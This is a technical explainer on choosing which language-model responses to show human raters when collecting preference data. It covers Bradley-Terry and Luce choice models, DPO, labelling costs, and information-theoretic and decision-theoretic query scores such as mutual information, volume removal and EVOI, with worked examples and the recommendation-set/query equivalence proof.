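# Choosing which responses to show human raters when collecting preference data

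## What raters are shown and what their answers are for

Preference data record which of two or more responses to the same prompt a rater likes best. Developers use these data to train language models on qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or clarity. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before a rater can choose, someone has to decide which responses to show. If a developer has thirty candidate responses to a prompt and the rater has time to compare two, the rater will see one of 435 possible pairs. If the rater could compare four at once, there would be 27,405 possible sets.

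Thirty is a realistic number. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, send each prompt to 30 openly available models from 12 families and then pay for a single comparison per prompt. Over the roughly 60,000 prompts of their main experiment that makes about 26 million possible pairs. (Their judge is another language model, not a person. This is common in the research, and it matters whenever a trial reports how many labels it saved.)

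The thirty responses are the *candidate pool*, the two or four that the rater sees are the *option set*, and the question "which of these is best?" is a *choice query*.

### From answers to a trained model

Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easy. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a rater can give useful feedback without being able to do the task well, whereas a demonstration is only as good as the demonstrator. A typical record is short. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred GPT-4's answer. The reward model's training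 data contain the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the preference.

To get from such records to training, developers assume that each response has a *utility* for the rater, a number for how good the rater finds it. Nobody observes this number directly. (In language model work the usual word is *reward*.) They also need a *response model*, which is an assumption about how the rater's answer depends on the utilities, including how often the rater errs. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

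P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of responses A and B. If they are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every utility changes nothing. As Liu and colleagues note, no amount of pairwise data can determine the absolute level.

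A *reward model* is a network that predicts these utilities. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's output layer with one that gives a single number, then training the model to make the recorded choices probable under the formula above. The loss for each comparison is −log P(chosen over rejected). In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

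Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the statisticians' survey, works through the derivation, and the idea is short enough to give here. Take the objective just described, high reward with a penalty on drift, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained model for that objective has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Turn this around, and the reward of a response equals

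β × log(trained model's probability / starting model's probability)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, which falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In both methods, a comparison has more weight in the update the more wrong the model was. If the current rewards implied an 88% chance of the rater's choice, the weight is 0.12, and if they implied an 88% chance of the opposite choice, it is 0.88. An expert who spends 15 minutes confirming what the reward model already predicts therefore contributes rather little, but the developer pays the same as for a comparison that contradicts the prediction.

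### Why human answers are scarce

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' guide, gives $2 to $5 per human comparison and recommends three annotators for each pair. Many teams use AI labels for everything. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This means a judge model's errors go in the same direction across the whole dataset, so collecting more of its labels won't average them out.

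In expert fields, the price per label is only part of the problem, because annotators need relevant expertise and each comparison may need several of them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sought annotators with relevant degrees, software engineering experience or language fluency for the STEM, coding and multilingual parts of a dataset of 40,476 comparisons. They asked for three to five independent annotators per comparison and banned the use of language models as aids. Over 6,400 people took part. The MultiPref dataset, described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four annotations for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two of them from people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. This redundancy is sensible, but it meant collecting nearly 42,000 labels for MultiPref.

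Comparing every pair is even less practical when the outputs are long. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) call for each annotator to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair of research reports, with at least three annotators per pair. At that rate, comparing all 435 pairs from a pool of thirty would take more than 200 hours of reading for one prompt. Spending more money doesn't speed this up, because customers must book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, according to Lambert.

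### What an answer does to a belief

Raters often disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Suppose a rater has a stable favourite in every pair and names it with probability p each time. Two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to p = 0.8, or one error in five answers. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and the rating scale also allowed "about the same". Judgements of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out when they tested models. Bradley-Terry would predict this instability, since responses with nearly equal utilities should get nearly random answers.

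A *belief* is a probability distribution over the utility functions that the rater might have, and each answer updates it by Bayes' rule. The smallest interesting case has two possible raters. One likes brevity, and for this rater a short answer is worth 1.4 more than a long one. The other likes thoroughness, and the long answer is worth 1.4 more. By the Bradley-Terry formula the brevity-lover picks the short answer 80% of the time and the thoroughness-lover picks it 20% of the time. Say the designer starts out 30% confident that the rater is a brevity-lover. The rater picks the short answer. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that answer and rescales:

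- brevity: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- thoroughness: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- new belief in brevity: 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63

Another independent answer of the same kind would bring it to 0.87. An infallible rater would have settled the matter with one click.

Suppose this rater instead sees a correct answer and a wrong answer of equal length, and both types would pick the correct one 90% of the time. If the rater picks the correct answer, the products are 0.27 and 0.63, and the belief in brevity is 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30, the same as before the question. The rater did the same amount of work as with the earlier options, but the designer learned nothing about which type the rater is. The choice of options matters because it changes how much the designer learns from an answer. Estimating that difference before asking is a separate problem.

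Ordinary reward model training fits the one utility function that makes the recorded answers most probable. It doesn't keep a probability distribution over possible utility functions, so it doesn't show what is still uncertain. A method that chooses its questions by uncertainty therefore needs a substitute for that distribution. Melikidze and colleagues use an ensemble of small networks and take the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

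### Choosing among more than two

When the option set S has k members, the natural extension of Bradley-Terry is Luce's choice rule. The rater picks option i with probability

P(i from S) = e^u(i) / (sum of e^u(j) over every j in S)

With four responses of utility 2, 1, 0 and 0, the chances of being chosen as the favourite are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If the rater ranks all four instead, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of such choices, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The chance of ranking them in the order listed is 0.61 × 0.58 × 0.5, or about 18%. With two options, both models reduce to Bradley-Terry.

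The formula makes the strong assumption that the odds between any two options depend only on their own utilities, whatever else is on the screen. Suppose a rater is indifferent between a formal answer and a chatty one, and the designer adds a near-copy of the formal answer. Luce's rule now gives each of the three a third, so the chatty answer drops from 50% to 33%. A real person would presumably still choose the chatty answer about half the time. Such cases are common because related models write alike, which fills candidate pools with near-copies. Lambert also lists offering more than two options among the things that may change people's answers.

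### How teams usually fill the option set

Most preference datasets come from fixed rules that don't use a belief. The simplest is to sample several responses from the model being trained and show raters two of them, so that they compare text the model actually produces. Lambert reports a widespread view that such "on-policy" data work best, but says the evidence is thinly documented. Samples from one model can be so similar that choosing between them means little, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises generating four to eight responses per prompt, using several models and several sampling temperatures (settings for how random the text is). Each comparison in Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference dataset is between responses from two of 17 models.

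Other rules look for a gap in quality. They differ a lot in how much judging they need before the pair even exists, as the counts in Melikidze and colleagues make clear:

| Rule | Responses to judge per prompt, with a pool of 30 |
|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 |
| Draw four, pair the best with a random one of the rest | 4 |
| Pair the best in the pool with the worst | 30 |
| Always pair the same large model with the same small one | 0 |

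UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI labels, was built by drawing four responses and keeping the best. Comparing the best response with the worst is practical when a language model does the scoring, but impractical with human experts, because someone would have to read all thirty responses to find those two.

Pairing a large model with a small one needs no judge, because the large model's response always counts as the winner. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, describes a mixture of approaches. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the mixture had 125,000 pairs that matched Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters against Qwen3 with 0.6 billion, another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. For the judged pairs, the Olmo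 team first upgraded both the judge and the models that wrote the responses, but the results got no better and sometimes got worse. The team guessed that every response had become good, so the winner and loser hardly differed. They then made sure that weak models were always included and used the worst response as the loser, which worked.

The zero-label rule has a cost of its own. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if the large model uses some stylistic feature in a share p of its responses and the small one in a share q, then a classifier that looks only at that feature guesses the winner with accuracy ½ + ½|p − q|. Say the large model writes bullet points 80% of the time and the small one 20%. Bullet points alone then predict the label with 80% accuracy, and collecting more data from the same couple never dilutes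 this. When they trained a small Olmo 2 model, the original many-model dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while single-couple versions lowered it by 0.14 on average. The many-model data also had a judge, so variety can't take all the credit, although adding more models without a judge did recover part of the loss for most of the models they trained. (The picture is less bleak elsewhere: Melikidze and colleagues found a fixed couple very good for DPO and poor for reward models.)

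Some expert datasets include a person's own writing among the responses being compared. In 4,899 of the 5,386 pairs (91%) in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert-written response beat a model's. Any feature that distinguishes the expert's prose from the model's, whether wisdom or just sentence length, should therefore predict the label.

### Prompts, options and batches

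"Choosing what to label" involves three decisions, and papers on the subject often address one while holding the others fixed.

The choice of prompts determines the topics on which the developer gets raters' preferences. The *Olmo 3* team tuned its mixture of prompts separately from its rules for pairing responses and found, counterintuitively, that adding more coding prompts lowered scores on coding benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues use every prompt they have and leave the question of which to choose to future work.

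The designer chooses *which options to show for a given prompt*. The prompt and the pool of responses are both fixed, as in the problem of the 435 pairs.

Raters usually receive comparisons in batches. In the contracts that Lambert describes, vendors deliver labels weekly, so the designer commits to thousands of comparisons before seeing any of the answers. A comparison that would be very useful by itself may add almost nothing to a batch with fifty others that test the same thing. Lambert warns of a related problem with rankings. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons (six for K = 4), but they are so strongly correlated that a reward model overfits if training treats them as unrelated examples.

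The distinction matters for interpreting results as well as for planning. If a method that picks both prompts and responses beats random choice, the gain might come entirely from dropping dull prompts, in which case someone with a fixed list of prompts would get none of it.

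## Measuring how much an answer would teach

A designer has to score each candidate option set before the rater sees it. The standard way is to work out the updated belief for each answer the rater might give, then average some measure of the result, weighted by how likely each answer is. Common measures are the uncertainty left in the belief, the amount of probability the answer removes, and the quality of the decision that the new belief supports.

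### Mutual information

Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty. For a belief that gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the possible utility functions, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. A fifty-fifty belief between two types of rater has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* is the expected fall in entropy from hearing the answer:

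I = H(belief now) − average H(belief after the answer)

Take the designer from the earlier example, who is 30% confident that the rater likes brevity and asks for a choice between a short answer and a long one. The entropy is 0.881 bits before the question. The rater picks the short answer with probability 0.38, which leaves 0.949 bits, and the long one with probability 0.62, which leaves 0.459. The average is 0.645, so the question is worth 0.236 bits. (A vote for the short answer actually makes the designer less certain than before, because it contradicts what the designer thought. The average can never rise, but the entropy after a particular answer can.)

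This formula is awkward to use when the belief covers the parameters of a large model. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearrange it so that only the entropy of answers appears:

I = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the utility function were known)

The first term is how unpredictable the rater's answer is to the designer. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if the designer knew the rater's utilities exactly, which is the part due to rater noise. In the example, the designer expects a 38/62 split, which has an entropy of 0.958 bits. Either type of rater picks the response they like less one time in five, so the second term is the entropy of an 80/20 split, 0.722 bits. The difference is again 0.236 bits.

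The second formula takes much less computation. Scoring the 435 pairs from a pool of thirty with the first formula takes 870 hypothetical updates of the belief, one for each possible answer to each pair. The second needs only predictions from utility functions sampled from the current belief. A designer with an ensemble of reward models can treat each network as one such sample. Suppose four networks put the chance that the rater picks A over B at 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the pair scores 0.53 bits. If all four networks had predicted 50%, the average would be the same but the pair would score zero. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because the score is high where plausible utility functions make confident but conflicting predictions.

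An answer is also more informative when the utility difference is larger. If two equally likely types of rater disagree about a pair, and each type's preferred response is better by 1, the answer provides 0.16 bits of information under the Bradley-Terry model. A difference of 2 gives 0.47 bits, and a difference of 4 gives 0.87. The most informative pairs are therefore those on which plausible raters would disagree strongly, which are also easy for a rater to answer.

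### Unpredictable answers that teach nothing

Dropping the noise term does no harm when the noise is the same for every question, because the term is then a constant. Without that term, the rule is to show whichever pair has the least predictable answer. Houlsby and colleagues discuss a method of this kind, maximum entropy sampling, which researchers proposed for regression problems with constant noise. In classification the noise varies, and the method can repeatedly ask about borderline cases.

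In preference data, the borderline cases are pairs of nearly identical responses, which have practically the same utility for every possible rater. A rater's choice between them is close to a coin flip, and its unpredictability comes entirely from noise.

| Pair | Entropy of the answer | Part due to rater noise | Mutual information | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short against long | 0.958 | 0.722 | 0.236 | 0.471 |
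| Correct against wrong | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Two near-copies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column is a score that was popular in robotics before mutual information. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used it to learn how people want a car to drive, and learned faster than with methods that did not choose their questions. Before Bayes' rule rescales the updated probabilities, their total has shrunk from 1 to P(a), the overall probability of answer a. The loss, 1 − P(a), is the *volume* that the answer removes. Averaging over the possible answers gives

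volume removal = 1 − Σ P(a)²

where the sum runs over the k options. This is largest, at 1 − 1/k, when all the answers are equally likely. Nothing in the formula depends on why they are equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a set of k identical options always reaches the maximum, although it teaches nothing and has the lowest possible mutual information. Their example of a nearly identical pair is a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. If the user's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10, the question divides the possibilities neatly in half, but nobody can answer it.

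According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method worked even though its highest-scoring question is useless, because the optimiser usually failed to find that question. It stopped at a local maximum instead, which happened to be a sensible question. A designer choosing from thirty written responses can't rely on this failure, because a computer can score all 435 pairs and will find the true maximum. Candidate pools also tend to contain many near-copies.

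Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated robot tasks with 100 simulated users, and learned the users' preferences faster with mutual information on all four. They then asked people 15 questions from each method, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a physical robot arm. Participants found the mutual information questions easier in every task, and could not tell apart several of the pairs that volume removal produced. The groups were small, but the results match what the formulas predict.

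Mutual information avoids the near-copy problem only if the response model allows for mistakes. If the designer assumes that raters never err, the noise term is zero for every pair, and the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second scores a full bit. Mutual information and volume removal then rank all pairs in the same order, because both depend only on how close the expected split is to fifty-fifty. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person answering.

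### Expected value of information

A designer may not care about the rater's utility function for its own sake. If the purpose is to pick one good option for this rater, the natural score is how much the answer is likely to improve that pick. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, define it in two steps. *Expected posterior utility* (EPU) is the average utility of the best recommendation after the answer:

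EPU(S) = Σ P(x from S) × (highest expected utility of any option, given that the rater chose x)

The sum runs over the options x in the set S, but the recommendation can be any option in the pool, including ones the rater hasn't seen. The *expected value of information* (EVOI) is EPU minus the expected utility of the best recommendation you could make without asking. The subtracted term is the same for every set, so the set with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI.

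Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with an example from Price and Messinger about four laptops, each scored on battery life and processor speed. A video editor cares only about speed, and a traveller only about battery life. A balanced user weights battery life at 0.52 and speed at 0.48. The three types are equally likely, and users answer without error.

| Laptop | Battery | Speed | Utility to editor | Utility to traveller | Utility to balanced user |
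|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.506 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.548 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.552 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.544 |

Whichever two laptops the designer shows, one type picks one laptop and two types pick the other. A split between 1/3 and 2/3 has an entropy of 0.918 bits, and there is no noise to subtract, so all six pairs have the same mutual information. They also tie on volume removal, at 0.444.

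Viappiani and Boutilier report an EPU of 0.841 for four of the pairs and 0.828 for the other two. (The features in the table, which the sums below use, give 0.848 and 0.835, with the same ranking.) The four better pairs are AB, AC, AD and BC, and the answer to any of them shows whether the user is an editor. If so, the designer recommends A, for a utility of 1. Otherwise the user is a traveller or a balanced user, and the designer recommends D, which is worth 1 to the traveller and 0.544 to the balanced user. The average over the three types is 0.848. Answers to BD and CD show whether the user is a traveller, but don't distinguish an editor from a balanced user. The best recommendation for those two types is A, which is worth 1 to the editor but only 0.506 to the balanced user, so the average falls to 0.835.

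Both cases leave one bit of doubt, between two types, but that doubt doesn't harm the recommendation equally. A balanced user would be nearly as happy with D as with C, their favourite, so there is little point in distinguishing balanced users from travellers. Showing A, C and D together would identify the type every time and raise the information from 0.918 to 1.585 bits, but EPU would rise only from 0.848 to 0.851. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*. Their main complaint about information-based scores is that often only a small part of the available information affects the recommendation.

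EVOI has its own weakness because it accounts for only the next question. If the designer in the earlier example of short and long answers were just 10% confident that the rater likes brevity, a vote for the short answer would raise this to 31%, and the long answer would still be the better recommendation. A vote for the long answer wouldn't change the recommendation either, so EVOI is zero, although the vote carries 0.105 bits of information. But two independent votes for the short answer would raise the designer's confidence to 64% and reverse the recommendation, so asking twice has some value. In another of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with very noisy answers, five of the ten possible pairs have an EVOI of zero.

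Vendrov and colleagues saw the effect of this short-sightedness in simulated recommendations from a catalogue of 1,682 films. They measured regret, the utility a user loses by getting the recommended film instead of the best one. Searching all pairs for the highest EVOI cut regret fastest over the first two questions, but needed six questions to reduce it to about a tenth of its starting level. A crude rule that draws two possible users at random from the belief and shows the favourite film of each needed only five.

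Choosing questions one at a time by mutual information is also short-sighted. Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that this method comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer paper from the same group, says there is no such guarantee, because the property the proof relies on doesn't hold when questions depend on earlier answers.

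The exhaustive search took Vendrov and colleagues more than a day, which has given EVOI a reputation for being impractical. With response pools this is hardly a problem. By their estimate the work for one set grows with the size of the pool, the number of sampled utility functions and the square of the set size. With thirty responses, 1,000 samples and pairs, that comes to roughly 50 million steps for all 435 pairs, which is very little for a computer. (There is also a shortcut through the *expected utility of selection*, which the next section explains.)

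### Reducing uncertainty or improving decisions

Roboticists have also debated what a learner should try to find out. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) represent a user's driving preferences as a set of weights on features such as speed and distance from other cars. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and found the best drive for each. The weights were spread out evenly, but the quality of the resulting drives fell into a few clusters, because many different weights lead to much the same drive. A question that distinguishes between two sets of weights with the same resulting drive reduces uncertainty about the weights without changing how the car behaves.

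They instead show two routes, each the best under some plausible weights, chosen so that mistaking one for the other would lead to the greatest loss, or regret. They compared this with mutual information on three tasks, using simulated users and up to ten questions. On the original driving task, both methods led to equally good behaviour, although mutual information estimated the weights more accurately. When they added more features, mutual information made little progress after the sixth question, while by the eighth the regret method had come very close to the best drive in three quarters of its runs. On the third task, which had a mobile robot and 19 weights, the regret method had nearly always found the best route after five questions. With mutual information, the route was still about 15% worse than the best one, on average, after eight.

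A practical drawback of the regret method is that it needs the best behaviour for each plausible utility function. That behaviour is easy to find in a pool of thirty responses, but if "behaviour" means a fully trained language model, finding it would take a training run for each function.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f(R, R′) that measures how well two reward functions agree for the purpose at hand. The score of a question is the answer to this: if one drew two reward functions at random from the updated belief, how well would they agree on average? Writing P(a | R) for the chance that a rater with reward function R gives answer a, the score is

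Σ average[P(a | R) × P(a | R′) × f(R, R′)] / P(a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers and the averages use the current belief, so the designer can compute it without updating anything. With a particular choice of f, the formula reduces to mutual information.

In the laptop example, let f be the share of the six possible pairs of laptops on which two users have the same preference. The traveller and the balanced user agree on four of the six pairs, and the editor and the balanced user agree on two. Questions that single out the editor then score 0.889 and questions that single out the traveller score 0.778, although both kinds yield 0.918 bits. So a designer can do better than counting bits even when the goal is to predict every comparison correctly rather than to make a recommendation.

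Ellis and colleagues tested versions of the score on artificial data, on a simulated robot that feeds a patient, and on Reddit comments. In the Reddit test, they asked questions about comments from a veterinary advice forum and tested the learned reward on a philosophy forum. Their versions beat mutual information in all three tests. But the Reddit test simulated raters as random weightings of automatic scores for things like sentiment and reading difficulty, which is very different from human judgement of long answers.

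Houlsby and colleagues have a good reply to these objections. A designer may not know in advance what a model will be for or what data it will be used on, or may want it to do well at many tasks. A measure of general uncertainty suits these cases because it makes no assumption about the task. In their experiments, BALD compared well with decision-based methods that had more information and took much longer to run. The reply seems to fit reward models well. A reward model will score responses that no rater has seen, from a language model that changes as training proceeds, and the developer may use it again on the next model. The developer isn't looking for the best of thirty responses to a prompt, so an error about mediocre responses can matter as much as an error about the best ones.

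Ellis and colleagues would answer that reuse strengthens the case against mutual information. Because it ignores which responses the reward model will score later, it can lead to using labels on parameters that hardly matter for those responses. They are right about this, but their method works only if the designer has a representative sample of the later material. Wilde and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about that. In the two driving tasks, the quality of the learned behaviour in training predicted its quality in new situations well, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.80, compared with less than 0.3 for the accuracy of the weights. In the mobile robot task, neither measure was predictive, because learning which areas to avoid on one route gave little information about the areas on another. A reward model that has learned about tact from condolence letters may have the same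 problem with code reviews.

### Which score to use

EVOI is the right score for a system that learns one person's taste in order to pick something for them, because it measures how much an answer is expected to improve the pick. When every available set has an EVOI of zero, the designer should switch to mutual information before concluding that there is nothing left to ask.

For a general reward model, mutual information is the sensible default. If the developer has a sample of the prompts and responses the model will judge, a score based on agreement over that sample is better in principle, and Ellis and colleagues' simulations support it. Those simulations used small models, and the gains probably won't carry over in full to a large neural network. Volume removal is a poor choice for either purpose, because it takes about as much computation as mutual information and rewards near-copies.

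A designer can also use the scores to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues stop when no question's mutual information exceeds its cost. This requires deciding how much a bit of information is worth, which is hard. EVOI is already in units of utility, so it is easier to compare with cost. Both calculations treat questions one at a time, so choosing a batch requires a method that accounts for overlap between questions, such as D-optimal design.

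Before relying on any of these numbers, the designer should find out how often raters contradict themselves, for instance by repeating some questions. If raters err one time in five on every pair, an answer can give at most 0.278 bits, whichever pair the designer chooses. Identifying which of eight equally likely types a rater belongs to takes 3 bits, so it would require at least eleven answers.

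## Why the best set to offer is also the best question

To find the choice query with the highest EPU directly, a designer has to go through every candidate set and find the best recommendation in the whole pool for each answer the rater might give. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that, if raters never err, the best menu is also the choice query with the highest EPU. The best menu is the k options that would serve the rater best if they could pick one and keep it, so the designer can search for it without evaluating any questions.

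### The value of a set as an offer

The *expected utility of selection* (EUS) is the average utility of the option that the rater picks:

EUS(S) = Σ P(x from S) × (expected utility of x, given that the rater chose x)

The formula for EPU is the same as the one for EUS, except that after the rater chooses x, it counts the utility of the best recommendation in the pool instead of the utility of x itself.

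A rater who never errs picks the option they like best, so EUS becomes the highest utility in the set, averaged over the utility functions in the belief. To compute this with 1,000 sampled utility functions, the designer finds the highest utility in the set under each function and averages the 1,000 numbers.

Options that are good individually can make a poor set. In the earlier laptop example, B and C have the highest expected utilities, 0.549 and 0.551, because they are moderately good for everyone. As a pair they have an EUS of 0.584, the lowest of the six pairs. Laptops A and D have lower expected utilities, 0.519 and 0.531, but the editor would take A and the traveller would take D, so the pair has an EUS of 0.848. Always showing raters the two responses with the highest predicted reward can easily produce a pair like B and C.

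Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem shows that, for a single question and a rater who never errs, the best set of responses to offer is also the best question to ask. The designer doesn't have to choose between the two goals, even though a good offer uses what the designer already knows about the rater and a good question is about what the designer doesn't know.

### The proof

Suppose the rater picks x from the set S. The designer could then recommend x, giving the rater what they would have taken from the menu. The best recommendation is at least as good as x, so EPU(S) ≥ EUS(S) for every set. This inequality holds even when raters make mistakes.

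The proof also uses an operator, which Viappiani and Boutilier call T, to turn a question into a menu. For each option x in S, the designer supposes that the rater chose x, updates the belief, and finds the best recommendation in the pool. T(S) is the set of these recommendations.

Now compare two ways of serving a rater. The designer could ask the question S and hand over the recommendation that goes with the answer, which gives an average utility of EPU(S). Or the designer could put all of those recommendations on the table and let the rater take one, which gives an average of EUS(T(S)). A rater who never errs takes the best item on the table, and this is at least as good as whatever the designer would have handed over. Since that holds for every utility function the rater might have, it holds on average too:

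EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S)

Let S\* be the set with the highest EUS. For any other set S of the same size,

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S\*) ≤ EPU(S\*)

so no question is better than S\*. If S is S\* itself, the chain begins and ends with the same number. Everything in between must then be equal, which means that EUS(S\*) = EPU(S\*).

(One detail needs care. T(S) can have fewer than k members, because some options may have no takers and different answers can lead to the same recommendation. If the designer shows laptops A, B and C, nobody picks B, and T returns only A and D. This does no harm, since an extra option never makes a menu worse for a rater who doesn't err, and the designer can fill the empty place with anything.)

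The argument doesn't depend on the form of the belief or of the utility function. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to options that vary continuously, such as the settings of a computer animation.

The theorem doesn't hold in reverse, because a set can be an excellent question but a bad offer. Laptops B and C, for instance, make as good a question as A and D.

When the designer shows S\*, the option the rater picks is also the best recommendation given that answer, so a rater who is happy with it can keep it and stop. A designer who wants the best response in a pool also doesn't need to invent responses just to test a preference. T replaces every invented option with a real one, so the best question about real options is at least as good as any question about invented ones.

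In *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) do ask about hypothetical outcomes, but for a different reason. Their real outcomes come from slow experiments, and they don't want to keep the decision-maker waiting.

### Five options and one unknown weight

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the theorem with five options that have two features each. A rater's utility is w times the first feature plus (1 − w) times the second. The designer knows only that w lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

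| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second feature | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expected utility | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

Without asking anything, the designer would recommend x2. The values of the ten possible pairs, for raters who never err, are:

| Pair | EUS (as an offer) | EPU (as a question) | Result of applying T |
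|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.662 | 0.672 | x1, x4 |
| x1, x3 | 0.521 | 0.622 | x2, x3 |
| x1, x4 | 0.674 | 0.674 | x1, x4 |
| x1, x5 | 0.536 | 0.646 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x3 | 0.654 | 0.662 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x4 | 0.567 | 0.658 | x1, x4 |
| x2, x5 | 0.560 | 0.631 | x2, x3 |
| x3, x4 | 0.661 | 0.669 | x1, x4 |
| x3, x5 | 0.507 | 0.673 | x1, x4 |
| x4, x5 | 0.556 | 0.662 | x1, x4 |

The pair x1 and x4 comes first in both columns, with the same value in each, as the theorem requires. The pair x3 and x5 is the second-best question, even though it is the worst offer in the table. Offering x2 alone would be better, and x5 isn't the favourite of any possible rater.

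Each question in this example splits the range of w at one point, the weight at which a rater likes the two options equally. For x3 and x5 that point is 0.474. Raters who pick x3 have an average weight of 0.237, and the best recommendation for them is x1, with an expected utility of 0.602. Raters who pick x5 have an average weight of 0.737, and the best recommendation for them is x4, with an expected utility of 0.737. The designer learns a lot from the answer, and in both cases then recommends an option the rater wasn't shown. The EPU is therefore 0.474 × 0.602 + 0.526 × 0.737 = 0.673.

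T replaces x3 and x5 with those two recommendations, x1 and x4. Raters are indifferent between x1 and x4 at a weight of 0.511, slightly above the 0.474 for x3 and x5. A designer who asks about x3 and x5 will therefore recommend x4 to raters with weights between 0.474 and 0.511, although they would be slightly happier with x1. Raters who choose between x1 and x4 directly get the one they prefer, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.673 and 0.674.

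### What the theorem saves

Calculating EUS involves only the options in the set, while calculating EPU involves every option in the pool. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore estimate that an exhaustive search is faster with EUS by a factor of the pool size, which makes it thirty times faster for a pool of thirty responses.

The savings that Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) measured in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* were smaller. On a database of 187 items, the search took 1,815 seconds with EPU and 405 with EUS. On one of 506 items, it took two weeks with EPU and two days with EUS. The savings were probably smaller because the utilities in these databases were mostly simple weighted sums. Once the designer has updated the belief about the weights, checking every item in the database adds little work.

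T also provides a much faster search, called *query iteration*. The designer starts with any set and applies T until the EUS stops rising. In the five-option example, applying T to x1 and x3 (EUS 0.521) gives x2 and x3 (0.654). Applying it again gives x1 and x4 (0.674), which T leaves unchanged. On the two databases, query iteration took 0.15 and 0.05 seconds.

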